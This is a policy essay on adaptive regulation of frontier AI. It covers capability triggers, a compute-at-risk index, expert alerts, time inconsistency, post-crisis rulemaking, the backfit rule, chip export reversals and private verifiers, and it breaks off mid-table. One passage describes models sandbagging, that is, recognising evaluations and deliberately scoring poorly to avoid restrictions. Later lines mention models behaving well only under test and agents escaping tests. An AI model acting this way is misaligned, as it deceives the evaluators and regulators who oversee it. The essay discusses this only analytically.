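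Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues in *Adaptive AI Laws* that such commitments are not enough because they don't apply to every lab, carry no penalties and leave a public decision to private companies. SB 53 has since weakened the second objection, because a large developer in California can be fined for breaking its own framework. The third objection still holds. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

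Skladany wants legislatures to pass laws now that take effect when AI reaches a set benchmark. One example is a ban on training models with material about human psychological weaknesses, such as herd behaviour, once the models are capable enough to exploit it. Developers would know years ahead which abilities trigger which rules. Skladany also says that legislators could change these laws as technology develops, which is true but makes the rules less stable than they sound.

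A law that uses a test to start a review needs one that will still be useful in several years. If the law names a particular benchmark, developers can train for it or deliberately score poorly on it. If the law lets an agency choose the test, it stays current but becomes less predictable.

Researchers have also shown that frontier models can recognise some evaluations and deliberately do worse on them, which they call sandbagging. A model might answer questions about viruses badly because it has worked out that a good score would lead to restrictions. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than a test that finds nothing. Evaluators can reduce the problem by examining the model's internal activity, by training it further on the task to see whether its score jumps, and by comparing test results with its behaviour in real use. All three methods require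 more access than an ordinary customer has.

### Rules that tighten when capabilities surge

A July 2026 proposal models its trigger on the countercyclical capital buffer, which banking regulators adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks must build up this extra capital when lending grows unusually fast and can use it when times are bad. The usual guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of lending to GDP has risen above its long-term trend. Regulators must consider the gap but can depart from it.

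Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies this to the models that laboratories use internally. Each model would get a score for the damage it could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". C is the model's effective training compute. A measures its autonomy and R its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Suppose a model has C = 2 × 10^26, A = 0.5 and R = 0.1, for a score of 10^25. Its developer then gives it better tools and connects it to more of the company's systems, which raises A to 0.8 and R to 0.4. The score rises to 6.4 × 10^25 without any further training, but a law that counts only training compute would treat the model the same as before.

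Models would need more outside testing, tighter restrictions on tools or slower deployment if they had higher scores, behaved inconsistently under pressure or had not been tested much by evaluators. Mehta would weight testing hours by the evaluators' level of access, with illustrative weights of 1.0 for access to the model's internals and 0.2 for an ordinary user's access. A thousand hours of testing with ordinary access would therefore count as 200.

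The surge trigger would follow an index that combines how fast these scores rise across the leading laboratories, benchmark trends, and any dangerous-capability thresholds that models cross. When the index rose, a public coordinator would have to explain publicly whether it was tightening the requirements. When progress slowed, the requirements could relax, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government. A model that crossed a threshold announced in advance could bring in stricter controls at once.

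The index has a flaw. It scores autonomy and reach relative to the leader, so the combined score can fall when the leader improves. Suppose two laboratories have models with equal compute and reach, and autonomy scores of 1 and 0.8. The leader then doubles its model's autonomy. Its score stays at 1 because it sets the scale, and the other model's score falls to 0.4. The combined score drops from 1.8 to 1.4 during the kind of surge that the index should detect. The benchmark trends and capability thresholds might still reveal the surge, but detection would then depend mostly on them.

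Mehta acknowledges that banks have chosen favourable assumptions to make their assets look safer. Regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's own calculation can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. AI developers could face a similar floor, based on standard tables for autonomy and reach. But Mehta also acknowledges that capabilities have no balance sheet, so auditors would have less to check, and that no equivalent of a central bank could provide emergency money if the buffers failed.

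### Expert warnings

Experts can notice a danger that no test or definition covers. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk duties. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate the model or designate it.

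An alert concerns a model, so it does not start a review of the Act. Its usefulness also depends on what the panel knows. The experts must be independent of AI developers, which protects them from pressure but rules out many of the people who know most about unreleased models. A company could therefore avoid alerts by giving outside researchers too little access to find anything that would warrant one.

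About a hundred experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, write the International AI Safety Report. They published the first edition in January 2025 and planned a new one each year, but reasoning models soon made a yearly schedule look too slow. The group therefore released an interim update on the gains from these models in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

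The interim updates show that experts can revise their assessment within months, but no government has to respond to the updates. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't issue rules. Under American transport law, the Department of Transportation must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and must give reasons if it refuses one. AI legislation could create the same duty to respond to a qualified alert or an interim update.

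Experts also disagree, especially when evidence is scarce and they can only declare an emergency or say nothing. In January 2020, the World Health Organization's emergency committee split over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency, and the organisation declared one a week later. A panel would find it easier to speak early if it could issue a lesser warning that starts a review but imposes nothing, and it could be wrong more often without doing much harm.

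### Should a trigger change the rule by itself?

Legislators can write a trigger that either starts a review or changes the rule automatically. Automatic change is faster, works even when the legislature is deadlocked, and lets legislators settle the response before a particular company has a product at stake. Xavier recommends it for agencies that use AI, so that if certain abilities or patterns of misuse appear, stricter access controls or a suspension would follow without a new decision.

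The drawback is that any mistake in the trigger carries over into the rule. Since 1970, American states have paid extra weeks of unemployment benefit when their unemployment rate passes a set level and is also at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much higher than in the previous two years, and benefits were about to end in many states while jobs were still scarce. Congress had to let states compare with an earlier year. An AI rule that tightened only while capabilities were rising could similarly relax when progress slowed, even though the models were as dangerous as before.

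A review lets someone notice such a mistake, but it also lets them do nothing about it. The US Federal Reserve has been able to raise its countercyclical buffer since 2016 but kept it at zero for at least the first eight years. The Bank of England, using the same international guide, raised its buffer to 1% and then cut it to zero when the pandemic struck in March 2020. Officials with discretion can reach opposite decisions from the same kind of evidence, and it isn't always clear afterwards who was right.

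Automatic change makes most sense for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. If a test shows that a model can help with biological weapons, the law could immediately require outside testing and better protection of the model's weights. If the result were a false alarm, the developer would lose some weeks of work. Permanent changes, such as a new definition of who has to comply, affect many more companies and should wait for a review. A temporary restriction could also take effect automatically and apply while officials decide whether to keep it.

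Legislators also have to decide what happens if the reviewer runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology looked at a proposed federal framework under which government evaluators would test each frontier model before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. Understaffing would make the requirement nearly meaningless. If developers had to wait for the evaluators to finish, they would have a reason to want them well staffed, but officials could hold up a model by working slowly.

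## What is lost when rules change often or in haste?

The main problem with changing rules often is that it discourages developers from working to comply. A developer that expects a safety duty to disappear within a year has little reason to build anything lasting to meet it, and one that expects the duty to change will often delay complying. When rules are made in haste, frightened legislators may write a bad rule and then find it hard to remove. The evidence on both problems is mixed, and most of it comes from outside AI.

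### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at every moment than by keeping a promise. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody lived on a certain flood plain, but once people have built houses there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for protection that a law against building there would have made unnecessary. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan today includes a step that will no longer look best when the time comes to take it.

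The problem can arise even with well-informed, far-sighted officials who agree on their goals. It arises because people act today on what they expect policy to be tomorrow. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so an official choosing π₂ treats it as fixed and picks the policy where

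(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan made in advance has an extra term:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term represents the effect of expected second-period policy on what people do in the first period. It is zero if people ignore future policy when making first-period decisions, or if those decisions do not affect society. Otherwise, an official who decides afresh in the second period will choose the wrong policy.

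Suppose a government announces that in two years AI developers must test dangerous models in isolated facilities, which cost $100 million each. If the rule takes effect, a developer with a facility can keep releasing models and earns $150 million more than one without, before subtracting the facility's cost. But if few developers have built a facility by then, officials will have to either halt much of the industry or postpone the rule, and postponing may well look better. A developer will therefore build only if it thinks the chance of the rule starting on time is above two-thirds (100/150). One earlier postponement might lower its estimate below that.

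The EU had understandable reasons for delaying its duties for high-risk AI systems at the last minute, but the delay did not reward companies that had prepared on time. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes warnings that changing the AI Act under American pressure could undermine hard-won protections.

Developers can also lose when a government cannot commit to keeping its rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. If the second company faces a weak safety minimum, the first can cut its spending on safety and leave the second to make up the difference, so the product may end up less safe than with no regulation. But minimums slightly above what each company would have chosen alone can make the product safer and both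 companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The companies would then want regulation, but they would lose much of that assurance if they expected legislators to drop the minimums soon.

Rules can still change, because the damage comes from making an unconstrained choice at each revision. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy can depend on facts that become known later. For example, a law that halves a compute threshold whenever an agreed measure of training efficiency doubles would be a commitment, even though the threshold keeps moving.

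### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about a rule can delay an investment that would be profitable on average. Suppose a developer is considering a secure facility that costs $100 million and would be useless to anyone else. Next year legislators are equally likely to keep or repeal the duty that makes the facility valuable. It will be worth $180 million to the developer if they keep the duty and $40 million if they repeal it.

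If the developer builds now, the facility is worth $110 million on average, for an expected gain of $10 million. If it waits a year, it has a 50% chance of gaining $80 million and a 50% chance of not building and losing nothing. That averages $40 million, or about $36 million after discounting by 10% for the delay. The developer should wait unless the facility would earn more than the $26 million difference during that year. If legislators guaranteed the duty for the life of the facility, building now would gain $80 million and the developer would have no reason to delay.

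Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) gives the standard account. Option value is a reason to keep rules stable wherever compliance requires expensive assets that a company can't resell.

The public also has options to protect, because some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be undone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that when society can learn about the risks of a technology like generative AI while adopting it, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make great efforts to keep their options open. They recommend, among other things, regulatory definitions that officials can update quickly.

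The two kinds of option value can conflict, because a government that keeps its own options open makes it harder for developers to plan. Developers may then delay the wrong things. A company racing its competitors might postpone a secure facility while the rules are unsettled, but it is much less likely to postpone its next model.

### How large is the effect on investment?

*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) compared investment by listed American companies with an index of policy uncertainty based on the number of newspaper articles that mention uncertainty about economic policy. When the index doubled, the average company's quarterly investment rate fell by about 8.7% of its usual level. The drop was larger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse, as the theory of option value predicts.

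Uncertainty tends to rise in recessions, when companies would invest less anyway, and statistical controls may not fully separate the two effects. Julio and Yook (2012) partly avoided this problem by studying national elections, many of which are scheduled long in advance. Across 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, companies invested on average 4.8% less in election years than in other years. However, an election makes many policies uncertain at once, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of any single rule.

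The closest parallel to a broken promise comes from electricity. Fabrizio (2013) studied American states that required utilities to buy renewable power. Some had earlier passed laws to open their electricity markets to competition and then repealed them. The renewable requirements prompted less investment in those states than in the others, apparently because companies remembered the repeals. Fabrizio could not assign the repeals at random, so other differences between the states may explain the gap.

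Nobody has done an equivalent study of spending on AI safety. If the figures carry over, unsettled rules would reduce long-term safety investment by roughly 5% or 10%. That is a real loss, but a badly outdated rule could easily do more harm. A history of reversals might have a larger effect than ordinary uncertainty.

### Repeated compliance and legal certainty

Each revision also costs money directly. Lawyers have to read it, engineers have to change test procedures, and managers have to retrain staff. Suppose each revision costs a company $300,000 and legislators revise the rule four times a year. The company then spends $1.2 million a year, which is 0.24% of annual revenue if it takes in $500 million and 12% if it takes in $10 million. Exempting small companies helps, as Schrepel points out, but a growing company still has to keep track of when it will lose the exemption.

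Frequent or hasty changes also raise a legal objection, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them before the state punishes them for breaking it. The EU's Court of Justice calls this legal certainty, and has held that EU rules must enable people "to know precisely the extent of the obligations imposed on them." The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that one way to fail at making law is to change it so often that people can't use it to guide what they do.

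American courts require regulators to give fair notice of a rule before enforcing it. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission decided that a single swear word on television could count as indecent, and it then applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. The Supreme Court set those decisions aside in 2012 because the broadcasters had not had fair notice. An AI regulator that broadened its definition of a reportable incident in June would face the same objection if it penalised a developer for not reporting a March incident that only the new definition covered.

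### Can a changing rule be predictable?

Schrepel thinks the case for stability fails to compare adaptive rules with outdated ones, which also impose costs. A drug company following old safety requirements, for example, may spend too much on procedures that no longer help and too little on dangers that scientists have since discovered. It also can't be sure which of the old requirements officials still mean to enforce. Schrepel thinks rules can change without losing legal certainty, as long as companies know when reviews will happen, which measurements will prompt a change and what procedure officials will follow.

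Schrepel compares adaptive regulation to traffic lights in Amsterdam that adjust their timing to the number of waiting cyclists and cars. Road users are no more confused than at ordinary lights, and many don't notice the difference. The comparison makes adaptive regulation look better than it is, because a cyclist only needs to know the colour of the light at that moment, while a developer has to know what the rule will be when a training run ends, perhaps six months from now.

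A notice period deals with that problem. Suppose officials review a compute threshold every January and any change takes effect the following January. A developer that starts a six-month run in March then knows which threshold will apply when the run ends. If officials could change the threshold at any time with immediate effect, the developer would not know this, even if they rarely did so. But with a notice period, at the recent sixfold rate of improvement, the old threshold would be considerably out of date by the time the new one applied.

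Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, found a case where an adjustable rule avoids time inconsistency. In their model, a company decides how far to push a technology that may be harmful, and it cannot undo any step. The company is less cautious than the regulator and learns more as it goes. The best rule under their criteria lets the company proceed untaxed up to a hard limit, which the regulator raises or lowers as it becomes more or less optimistic.

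The regulator has no reason to abandon this rule later. If the company stops before reaching the limit, it must have learned something discouraging. The regulator is more cautious than the company, so it would also want to stop if it knew the same thing. It therefore has no reason to offer easier terms to get the company to continue, and the company gains nothing by stopping as a bargaining tactic.

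Koh and Sanguanmoo also explain why the limit must be firm. When a technology's possible harms are rare and extreme, each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident. It may keep going on evidence that would not satisfy the regulator, and without a limit, even a small difference in caution can lead to a very bad outcome. Their model assumes that a regulator can see how far the technology has gone and enforce a limit on it. That is a demanding assumption for AI, since outsiders badly misjudged the computation behind recent models.

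### Planned adaptation

A few government programmes have tried to combine stability with regular revision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-examining a rule and also seek new evidence for that purpose. They looked at 32 American initiatives to revise existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found only five that qualified: air quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

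Six of the initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the results to change a rule. Other agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence.

American air quality rules show what scheduled reviews can do. Officials first regulated visible smoke. When researchers found that smaller particles did more harm, the government switched to regulating particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit on those under 2.5. Congress paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review creates demand for evidence, whereas few people will fund research on a question that officials consider closed. This matters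 for AI because regulators know little about which safeguards work.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. In aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes, but authorities have carried out over 80% of the more than 10,000 recommendations it has issued across all kinds of transport. Companies can cope with frequent investigations more easily than with frequent rule changes.

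Planned adaptation is rare, and McCray and colleagues found that no agency had promoted it enthusiastically. Officials worried that companies would not take a rule seriously if it might soon change, that revising it would look like weakness, and that their agencies could not afford the reviews. Regulated companies did not ask for it either. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies would prefer "a poorly conceived rule" to one that keeps changing and upsets their plans.

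There is still little evidence that planned adaptation produces better rules. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener note that researchers have rarely studied how often agencies use periodic review or how well it works. Their earlier working paper, which Wiener presented at Harvard Kennedy School, aims to help governments choose among kinds of adaptive regulation, including experiments, scheduled reviews and automatic adjustments. ACUS, an official American advisory body on agency procedure, warns in *Periodic Retrospective Review* that reviews can themselves create uncertainty about whether a rule will survive, and suggests that agencies might limit them to the most important rules.

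Writers on AI have taken up the idea with more confidence than this record supports. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* would make it the default, but warns that people react to regulation, for instance by evading it, so a revised rule may face a problem that the old one helped create. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) borrows the approach from environmental policy. It stresses that the approach depends on up-to-date information about the systems in question, but AI companies hold most of that information.

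### Three accidents and the rules that followed

People often say that rules written after a disaster are bad rules. The aftermath of three well-known accidents gives only partial support for this.

| Event | First binding measure | What it required | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | About six weeks, in the US | Shutdown of similar reactors until operators made specific changes | Sensible first orders, followed by too many requirements at once |
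| Fukushima, March 2011 | Days in Germany, under three weeks in Japan, a year in the US | Closures in Germany, backup power in Japan and the US | Costly in Germany, mostly well received in the US |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Five weeks, in the US | Five-minute pauses in trading | Useful, and revised several times |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. In May 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants with the same manufacturer's reactors to stay shut until they had made the backup water supply more reliable, added an automatic shutdown and trained operators on a simulator of the accident. These orders dealt with causes that investigators already understood. They could have come much earlier, because a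 similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 and operators there had made the same mistake, without serious damage.

The trouble began in 1980, when the NRC added a long list of further requirements. The next year, senior NRC managers who had surveyed the utilities concluded that the pace and nature of regulatory action had created a potential safety problem of unknown size. Plant staff who are busy carrying out changes have less time to run the reactor. Even so, American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, although the industry's own inspection body, founded in 1979, may deserve as much credit as the NRC.

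After a tsunami knocked out the power that cooled three reactors at Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a year to issue new orders. It ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators that would work if everything else failed, and ordered 31 reactors of designs like Fukushima's to install reliable vents. Even after taking a year, the NRC had to replace the vent order in 2013 because the original did not require the vents to work once the core had started to melt.

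Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut for three months. That summer it passed a law closing them permanently and the rest by 2022. Less than a year earlier, the same government had extended the reactors' lives. German courts later held the temporary closure of one plant unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner a hearing. In 2016 the constitutional court ruled that companies deserved compensation for some investments they had made relying on the extension, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that air pollution from the coal plants replacing the lost power caused roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year. The phase-out was not just a panicked reaction, since many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades.

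In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. On June 10, before investigators had published a full explanation, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a six-month pilot rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. Officials extended the rule to more shares, and from 2013 replaced it with price bands that prevent most extreme trades.

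On August 24, 2015, the new system caused almost 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds, which made those funds' prices harder to work out. The exchanges then changed how trading restarts, and the commission made the system permanent in 2019. Regulators had written the first version quickly and on limited evidence, but a mistake would have delayed investors' trades by only a few minutes.

These accidents are too few and too famous to show how post-accident rules usually turn out, but they suggest that speed alone is a poor guide to quality. All three responses were fast, yet the first order after the 737 MAX crash in Indonesia was too weak, the German closures were very costly, and the trading pauses worked fairly well. How much harm a mistake would do and how easily officials could correct it mattered more than speed.

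### Romano's critique of crisis legislation

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has made the best-known case against legislating in a crisis. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano examined the law that Congress passed in July 2002, after accounting frauds had brought down Enron and WorldCom. Romano reviewed the existing research on several of the law's main requirements and found little evidence that they would improve companies' accounts or performance. One requirement banned accounting firms from selling many other services to companies they audit, but most studies had found no link between those services and worse audits.

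According to Romano, such requirements became law because people had been promoting them for years before the scandals. A crisis pressures legislators to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that are already available. Later the evidence improves, but the law stays because repealing it takes as much effort as passing it. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano recommended that crisis laws carry a sunset clause and that regulators have more room to grant exemptions and run experiments.

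John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied that this remedy would mainly help the industry. He argued that reform can often pass only in a crisis, because investors are numerous, poorly organised and attentive only after a disaster, while banks and accountants pay attention all the time. If a law has to pass again five years later, when the public has lost interest, the industry will be in a much stronger position to defeat it.

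Other critics, including Prentice and Spence (2007), argued that Romano had read the research too negatively. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than a hundred later studies. They found that companies' accounts had probably become more reliable and that compliance costs had fallen over time, but that nobody could say whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs. In 2007, regulators also simplified the audits of companies' internal controls, which had been one of the law's most expensive parts. So a law written in a crisis can be changed later, at least where an agency controls the details.

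*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener, looked beyond finance to oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, Europe and Japan. It found that some crises led to new laws or agencies, others to small adjustments, and some to very little. The response depended largely on which explanation of the event people accepted and on existing institutions and ideas. Because the contributors studied prominent crises, their cases can't show how often disasters change the law, but they are evidence against the view that panic always produces overregulation.

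Despite their apparent disagreement, Romano and Coffee both think that what happens after a crisis depends heavily on proposals drafted before it. When California returned to parts of SB 1047 in 2026, legislators at least had two years of criticism of the bill to draw on.

### The backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has formal limits on when it can require changes, called "backfits", at plants it has already approved. Under the rule it adopted in 1988, it could normally require a backfit only if an analysis showed that the change would substantially increase overall safety or security, and that the increase justified the direct and indirect costs.

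Suppose a new pump would cost $20 million and reduce the yearly chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000. The plant will run for another 30 years, and an accident would do $100 billion of damage. Ignoring discounting, the expected benefit is 30 × 0.00001 × $100 billion = $30 million, so the pump passes a cost-benefit test. If it reduced the chance by only 1 in 200,000, the benefit would be $15 million and the pump would fail the test. The decision therefore depends on a very small probability that engineers can estimate only roughly.

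The main exception covers changes needed for "adequate protection" of the public, the basic level of safety that the law requires whatever the cost. Changes that bring a plant back into line with its existing licence are also exempt. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because that version seemed to let the commission consider costs when deciding what adequate protection means. The commission rewrote the rule, and the court upheld the new version in 1989.

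After Fukushima, the NRC ordered the portable equipment and the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so they did not have to pass the rule's cost-benefit test. It could not easily justify new instruments for the used-fuel pools that way, so it exempted that order from the rule. Its staff also proposed filters to catch radioactive material leaving the vents. The calculated benefits were lower than the costs, but the staff thought other considerations justified the filters. The commissioners declined to order them in 2013. Supporters of the rule can argue that it prevented an expensive measure of doubtful value, while critics think it gave too little weight to a disaster that had just happened.

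An AI version of the nuclear backfit rule would protect a developer that had built its systems around the old requirements. A regulator could change the rules for new models fairly freely but would have to justify new demands on those already in use. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster even as roughly as engineers can for a reactor, so regulators who had to show benefits in dollars could rarely require anything. If they could instead justify demands as necessary for adequate protection, they would need a standard for it, which no AI law has yet defined. And since developers replace their models within months, old models need protection from new demands much less than reactors that run for decades.

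### The chip rule that lasted four months

The United States made and dropped a major AI rule within a few months. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued worldwide controls on exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy freely. Most other countries were each limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time through 2027, but could obtain more by meeting security conditions. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

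On May 13, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The administration said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. It promised a replacement but gave no date.

The effects varied by country. Poland and India, which would have faced the new limits, could go on buying without them. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licences under the older controls from 2023. Both announced huge data centre projects with American companies that week, but the Commerce Department did not authorise the first large sales to their main AI companies, of up to 35,000 advanced chips each, until November. The withdrawn rule would have capped their purchases but also told them in advance how to qualify for more, whereas under the older controls they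 had to negotiate.

Because the rule never took full effect, nobody can measure how much it would have helped security or reduced sales. Nvidia's shares rose about 3% on the day the planned withdrawal was reported, which suggests that investors expected the withdrawal to help the company, but one day's share price is weak evidence. Companies had spent four months preparing for requirements that were then withdrawn. The reversal doesn't seem to have reduced AI investment overall, since the largest technology companies sharply increased their spending on data centres that year.

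The cost of repeated changes is easier to measure in US controls on chip sales to China. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the limits set in 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales in return. After such changes, a company has good reason to doubt that designing a product to fit the current limits is worth the expense.

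## Who should hold the power to revise, and what stops them from weakening the rules?

Anyone who can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. Some people would give the power to revise AI rules to legislatures, others to expert agencies, private verifiers or AI developers. Developers have revised their own rules most often, so their safety frameworks are the main evidence of how people use this power when nobody else has to agree.

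### The legislature

The argument for letting the legislature revise the rules is based on consent. A rule on frontier AI can keep a company's main product off the market or leave the public exposed to a danger, so voters should be able to remove the people who made it.

The main objection to giving legislatures this power is that they are slow. Defenders of legislatures can reply that slowness also protects a good law, because an industry that wants to weaken it must win votes in public.

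That protection starts only once a bill has passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it became law. Legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 and three other California bills, two on companion chatbots and one on AI in health care, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

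### An expert agency

A legislature can set the aims and let an agency update the details. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said regulators should be able to update rules as needed, but legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make updates from the bill that same month. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test the largest models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block or reverse a release.

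Critics worry about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Companies hold the information the agency needs and can offer its staff better-paid jobs. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

Agencies may also have too few people. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, compared with the 36 people in the EU's AI evaluation unit. An early version of California's SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission set AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

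Supporters reply that fees from companies can pay for more staff. Such fees cover nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and drug reviews have become much faster since Congress introduced the fees in 1992. But an agency that depends on an industry's fees may become more reluctant to upset that industry.

### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

Some proposals would give an agency the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until its maker shows it is safe. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, which combines mandatory tests with a veto. The rules are easy to revise because the regulator can demand a better test for the next drug without a new statute. Companies cooperate because most of their future profits depend on drugs that still need approval.

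Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks:

- The regulator knows what it is approving. A molecule stays the same after approval, while customers can fine-tune a model or give it new tools.
- Researchers know what to look for. They have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, but an AI model may cause a kind of harm that nobody has imagined.
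- The regulator can see the tests. Drug trials involve hospitals and outside scientists, while an AI developer can test a model privately and keep poor records.
- An unapproved drug can sit safely on a shelf. Thieves can copy an unreleased model's weights, so a regulator might need to approve training as well as release.

Even the FDA struggles to get evidence about drugs after approving them. It required 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later companies had completed 26 of them.

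Carpenter and Ezell do not consider these problems permanent. Better tests would help, and regulators could detect large training runs through the companies that supply the computing power. Their argument is weaker against Amodei's proposal, which covers four named risks and lets the government reverse a release. The argument still applies to models that customers modify and to models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

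### Licensed private verifiers

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out another option in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and compete for clients, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed.

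If AI agents learned a new way to escape from tests, a private regulator could change its clients' testing rules within days. A competing regulator might then find a cheaper method that worked just as well. Hadfield and Clark think this competition would draw more money and talent into regulation than government agencies can attract.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. The government could revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but only if it can tell which regulators are lenient. Suppose a good regulator lets through a disaster once in 1,000 years and a bad one once in 100. Over five years, the good one has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the bad one 95%, so the government would also have to look at near misses or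 test regulators by giving them models with hidden flaws.

California's SB 813 was originally similar to this idea. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, the Attorney General would have granted private bodies three-year licenses to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later removed both the certification system and the presumption.

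Governor Newsom signed a much milder law on September 9, 2026, citing "concerns raised in recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and it must review them regularly. Under the law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. A developer can pay its verifier, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

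A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 should help create competent verifiers, but it does not create a regulatory market because no one is required to hire them.

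### The developers themselves

Developers know their models best and can change a test as soon as it stops working. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes itself as a "living document". But developers also have the strongest interest in loosening the rules, because a strict safeguard can delay a product.

Published frameworks show changes in both directions.

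| Date | Change | Direction |
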